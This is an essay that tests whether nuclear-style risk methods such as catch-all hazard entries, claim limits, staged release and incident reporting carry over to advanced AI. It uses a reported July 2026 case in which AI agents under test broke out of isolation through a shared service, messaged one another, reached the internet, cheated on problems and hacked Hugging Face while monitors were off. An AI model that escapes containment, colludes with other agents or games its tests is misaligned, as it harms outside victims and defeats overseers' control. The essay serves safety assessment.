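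*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage, and emphasizes containment and monitoring more in the early stages, when it has less evidence about how the model behaves.

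News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a further proposal, from 30 November, that developers across the industry show their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of several common measures. Perplexity is easy to compare across similar kinds of models, but it measures general ability rather than any particular danger. A limit based on it would apply without anyone having to specify the failure it guards against, much like the ceilings on reliability claims for nuclear software.

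## How far do these rules carry over to failures of advanced AI that nobody has listed?

The rules for reactors, aircraft and cars depend on facts about those machines as well as on the care people take with them. For example, a reactor's design changes slowly, and a pump does not behave differently because an engineer is testing it. Six such facts matter most.

| Condition | What engineers can do when it holds |
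|---|---|
| The system stays the same | Apply past tests and failure rates to future use |
| Relevant failure data exist | Estimate failure rates and set an allowance for surprises |
| Specialists share accepted models | Stop testing alternatives to those models |
| Barriers fail independently | Multiply the barriers' failure probabilities |
| The system behaves the same under test | Treat tests as a sample of real use |
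| There is time to learn from operation | Start small and correct mistakes before expanding |

None of these holds perfectly for reactors either, as the flooded diesel generators at Fukushima showed. An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how far each holds for AI.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that AI agents (models that can take actions such as running code) had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face did not then know which model was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had done it.

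OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found flaws in a shared service inside the test environment, left messages there for one another, and reached the internet through it. They then searched for answers to problems they could not solve, breaking into outside systems that might contain them. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible.

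The safety assumption that the agents were isolated proved false, although OpenAI had tested the barrier around them and considered it sound. The safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products were not running, and neither were the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

### Had anyone listed the failure?

Parts of this failure were well known. OpenAI would not have isolated the agents unless someone had considered what they might do outside. Reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend, has been familiar for at least a decade. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) had included harmful coordination between AI systems among the dangers that assessors should consider. OpenAI does not say in its post whether any of its published risk documents had listed agents on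 unrelated tasks pooling their discoveries to escape a test.

The answer would depend partly on how broad the list's entries were. An entry such as "a model escapes its test environment" covers the July incident, while a list of specific escape routes might not. But a broad entry protects people only if it leads to a precaution, such as running the monitors during tests as well as in products.

Part of the company also knew about the failure before July, because an internal team had noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. When the shared service broke down on 4 July, the people leading the response did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs or failed to act on them. This resembles the Space Shuttle accidents, where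 engineers knew about the seals and the foam but NASA underestimated the danger. A longer list of hazards would have helped only if someone able to stop the tests had learned what the team noticed in May.

### Testing the conditions

AI models change far more than reactors do. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI model to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the test environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the July model. If a test early in that run had found neither behaviour, it would have been poor evidence about the finished model.

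Developers can partly fix this by freezing a model after training, but they would also have to freeze its surroundings, such as the instructions and supporting software it runs with. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A safety case for the model in ChatGPT therefore cannot be reused for the same model in a research test.

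Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, judge that there are too few AI incident reports for robust statistics, and that old reports may not be informative about new models. They mention biological weapons as an exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is weaker for future models, since it comes mostly from years when attackers had less capable models.

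Developers can run thousands of tests, but the July agents also undermined the assumption that test runs are independent. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. If the agents can leave messages for one another, one agent's discovery can cause hundreds of failures at once, and 1,000 clean runs may be little better as evidence than a single long run.

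Nothing in AI safety yet deserves the exemption that the NRC gives to consensus models. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) found no agreement in industry on which methods were sufficient for evaluating machine learning in safety-critical uses. For their risk model, Murray and colleagues look for benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with high citation counts and a place on influential leaderboards. These indicate wide adoption, which is only one of the NRC's criteria, and a popular benchmark may still be a poor guide to harm. They also exclude any benchmark on which the best models already score close to the maximum, so as models improve, researchers may have to replace a benchmark soon after they have learned to interpret it.

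The barriers around an AI system can share causes of failure just as a reactor's can. In July, OpenAI had not extended all its protections to internal tests, and that single gap removed both the product safeguards and the monitors. Independence is harder to claim for AI than for reactors, because an agent that gets past one barrier might look for a way round the next, which a flood does not do. In their 2026 work on decision-makers' understanding, Barrett and colleagues point out that attacks on the assurance infrastructure can themselves be a route to harm. Before OpenAI stopped them, the July agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Any monitor that depended on that cluster could have failed along with the isolation.

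AI most clearly violates the condition on behaviour under test. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer to their problem by cheating. They concluded from public documents about the test that the scoring also checked how they had found the answer, so in many cases they went on attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents were acting on a false belief about the test.

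This test seems to have brought out worse behaviour than ordinary use would. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed in their messages. Customers rarely set a model an impossible task and let it work for days. People usually worry about the opposite error, in which a model behaves better in a test than in use, for instance by hiding a dangerous ability. Because a test result can be misleading in either direction, a developer can't correct for this by always adding a margin on the same side.

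About six weeks passed between the first internal observation and the breach of Hugging Face, which is long enough for a company to investigate a warning. There was much less time to learn once the breach began. The agents had spread to several groups of servers by the next day, and OpenAI's own alert came eight days after the first intrusion. The agents regained access to the internet on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the damaged service. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind an alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Reactor operators also have rules for the first half hour of an emergency, but their safety analysts normally have years to study what went wrong before the same conditions arise at a similar plant.

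### How risk models for AI search for hazards

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt PRA to AI without expecting to list every accident. They organise the search around four aspects of a system: its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its "affordances" (such as tools, permissions and connections), and the parts of society it could affect. They divide each aspect into narrower groups and then into individual hazards, and they expect assessors to add others relevant to the system at hand.

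The assessors imagine each aspect in turn at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. For the July tests, they might leave the models' skills as they were and ask what would happen if the agents had full internet access. They would ask this even though OpenAI had blocked the access and nobody knew how an agent might get round the block.

The assessors then look at pairs of aspects, because an ability that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with a permission. They trace accidents forward from the system and backward from the harm. They also consider both incompetence (failing at something people want) and competence (succeeding at something people don't want). Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, which traditional lists of component failures tend to miss.

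Assessors estimate the risk in broad bands instead of exact probabilities. There are nine bands for likelihood, from at least 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion, and six for severity. The assessors record their evidence and assumptions for every scenario. If team members still disagree after discussing their reasons, the method uses the highest of their revised estimates.

The summary for decision-makers shows the highest risk level found in each group of scenarios and overall. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious scenario, but the risks are not added up as they are in a reactor PRA. Thirty separate scenarios with a probability of 10⁻⁴ each would have a combined probability of about 3 × 10⁻³, but the summary would show the same risk level as for one of them. A careful reader could notice the difference from a second table, which counts the scenarios in each band.

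Wisakanto and colleagues recommend "ample buffer" for risks that nobody is aware of, but they don't say how much, and they accept that their method cannot fully deal with such risks. They also set no rule for when the search for risks has gone far enough. The assessors decide and record their reasons. When the tool was described, it was still an early version undergoing its first user tests.

### A place for the missing pathways

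Murray and colleagues aim to quantify risks, such as the chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks cause more than a given amount of damage in a year. They combine four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They estimate these first without AI and then with it.

The modellers start with lists of attackers, targets and methods, which gave 560 combinations in their cyber example. They drop the implausible combinations and favour those that have been common in the past, with a few novel ones for variety. They acknowledge that this biases the model towards familiar attacks, but argue that novel ones are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument may be reasonable for the total cost of cybercrime, most of which comes from common attacks. It is weak for a safety case about catastrophe,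 where a rare new attack could matter more than all the common ones.

Their mathematics already has a place for what the list omits. Suppose an attacker can enter a system in two independent ways, which succeed with probabilities of 10% and 20%. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28

Analysts normally add a "leak" term for routes that the model leaves out. With a leak of 10%, the result is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.35. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero to keep their first version simple, but do not claim to have included every route.

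The better a developer defends against the listed attacks, the more the total depends on the leak, which the model sets to zero. If the two listed attacks succeed 0.1% and 0.2% of the time, the total is about 0.3%. A leak of 1% raises it to about 1.3%, more than four times as much.

To test whether their expert review could catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and it checked whether he could spot a wrong number, which is easier than noticing that an attack has been left out.

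The estimates of how much AI helps an attacker also rely on few experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, used a panel of nine experts for one scenario. The researchers also used language models to produce estimates at scale, which one expert checked for implausible values. Murray and colleagues add that their method probably understates the total if a few extreme events cause most of the damage. The method also leaves out the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack as it becomes easier, which would raise the risk further.

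### Do such numbers mislead?

One objection is that a probability for unlisted failures has no clear meaning. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* cites Dow's (2012) condition that for a probability to be measurable, "the range of possible outcomes must be known with certainty". Nobody knows that range for an advanced AI system. The paper concludes that at the highest level of ignorance, people can no longer make reliable quantitative statements and must rely on qualitative judgement.

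Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category formally meets the condition but does not supply a number. The objection is right about this, and it also applies to a reactor PRA. Advanced AI differs from reactors here only in degree, in that reactor analysts can at least count past surprises in similar machines.

A more practical objection is that people may not be able to make reliable estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts that quantitative methods are not always feasible or appropriate, partly because the science of measuring AI is immature. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that people struggle to tell very low probabilities apart, and that nobody can properly check an estimate for an event that has never happened. But they argue that an order-of-magnitude estimate with its reasons written down is still more useful than calling a danger "plausible".

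Murray and colleagues reply more convincingly that a number can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and the damage does not rise, its makers have to re-examine it, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is consistent with almost any result. But this works only for harms that happen often. A decade without a catastrophe would be consistent with a forecast of one in 10,000 years even if the true rate were one in 100 years. For such harms, the figures are useful for finding which assumption matters most, but a factor of two in them should not decide whether a system passes.

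The July incident gives some support to Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases make developers reason worse. OpenAI had tested its isolation, so a safety case written in June could have cited those tests and made everyone more confident in a barrier that was already failing.

Yet OpenAI also had the evidence that would have contradicted such a case. It lacked a way to connect a strange observation in May with a decision in July to restart the tests. A written claim that agents under test cannot reach the internet would have given the May team something specific to challenge. This supports writing a short case that people keep revising, rather than a long one written once. Feakins and colleagues dispute a suggestion by other AI researchers that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. The missed warnings suggest that such arguments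 matter at least as much for the most capable ones.

### An illustrative case

Suppose a developer claims that the chance of a model under internal test causing serious harm outside the company is at most 10⁻⁴ per year, and is 95% confident in the claim. With no other information, the worst-case bound on the risk is about 0.05, nearly all of it from the 5% doubt. Few people would accept a test programme with a one in 20 chance of serious harm each year, so the developer has to say something about how bad things would be if the claim were wrong. If the risk would then be 10⁻², the total is:

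(0.95 × 10⁻⁴) + (0.05 × 10⁻²) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴

| Annual risk if the claim is wrong | Total annual risk | Share that comes from the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 34% |
| 10⁻² | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 84% |
| 10⁻¹ | 5.1 × 10⁻³ | 98% |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10⁻² | More than 99% |

The developer's case therefore depends more on the 10⁻² than on the original claim. To support that figure, the developer could look at what happens after isolation fails. If agents would escape about once a year, someone has to stop 99 of every 100 escapes before they do serious harm. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 300 rehearsed escapes, all stopped in time. The rehearsals would have to be independent, and the agents would have to behave as they would in a real escape. Both conditions were among those that failed in July.

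OpenAI's retrospective findings are similar evidence. Besides the hundredfold reduction from the ChatGPT setup, the company found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If every escape without safeguards ended in serious harm, a hundredfold reduction would bring the risk to 10⁻².

OpenAI's two estimates warrant caution. They measure a tendency to attack infrastructure in one evaluation, not the chance of serious harm. OpenAI also made both after the event, when it knew what to look for, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it.

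Most importantly, the safeguards have to be running, and in July they were off. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they are off when isolation fails, and that serious harm is then certain. The risk if the claim is wrong rises from 0.01 to about 0.06, and the total risk rises to about 3 × 10⁻³, five times the earlier figure. A developer who wants credit for 10⁻² should show that no test can start without the safeguards. Evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour would be better still, such as a test network with no connection to the outside world.

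### Which of the older devices transfer?

A catch-all entry for unlisted failures carries over to advanced AI if someone gives it a value above zero and has a way to correct it. Developers could publish a dated list of the failures they have considered, and an outside body could record whether each later incident was on it. If four of the first ten incidents were not on the list, the developer would set the catch-all entry at two-thirds of the listed risk. With so few incidents, the 95% range would run from about a seventh of the listed risk to nearly three times as much, and the calculation assumes that unlisted incidents are no more severe than listed ones. The estimate would still be better than zero. The entries on the list must be narrow, because a developer who lists only "loss of control" will never record an unlisted incident.

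Claim limits are the easiest device to adopt because they need neither a complete list of failures nor a long record. ONR caps claims for nuclear software partly because copies of a program share its faults, and copies of an AI model do too. Where an AI safety case contains no failure rate, a regulator could limit what a safeguard may justify. For example, it might bar a developer from relying on isolation alone when testing a model that can find new security flaws. This would resemble aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. OpenAI has built similar protection into its network controls, which are intended to keep any single compromise from opening a route to the internet. Someone other than the developer has to set such a limit for it to work, because a company under pressure to release a model can relax its own rules.

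Staged release would not have prevented the July breach, because the main model was never going to be released. For a model that can act on other computers, the first stage is training and testing. From then on, developers need to limit its access and how many copies run, and be able to undo what it does. OpenAI could stop its agents, but some had already copied private evaluation data to a public page, and nobody can be sure of recalling data that strangers may have downloaded. Staging works better for harms that build up gradually than for those that a small trial can cause in full.

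Incident reporting is more valuable for AI than the short safety record suggests. In the illustrative case, a year without serious harm would reduce the 5% doubt only to 4.95%, while one serious incident would raise it to 84%. Minor escapes could provide the same information sooner, without waiting for serious harm. If they would happen five times a year if the claim were wrong and once in 20 years if it were right, a year with none would cut the doubt from 5% to about 0.04%. If the developer notices only one escape in five, a year with none noticed would cut it only to 1.9%. The benefit therefore depends heavily on detecting escapes and on people reporting them to someone who can act.

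Reports from victims also help. Hugging Face published what it knew before anyone had identified the model, and OpenAI made the connection the day after its own alarm. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn how far its agents had gone.

Outsiders can search for defeaters in an AI safety case as they can in any other, provided they have enough access. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the usual difficulty, which is that a company's own auditors can see the system but are not independent, while independent auditors often cannot see enough. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the July agents' behaviour, but only after the breach. An outsider reviewing the tests beforehand might have asked, without knowing of any security flaw, what an agent would do when a problem had no solution. That question would have led straight to the 198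 problems that no model had solved. But OpenAI's own staff had already seen the agents misbehaving in May and the tests continued, so a reviewer who raises a defeater also needs the power to block the tests until someone has answered it.
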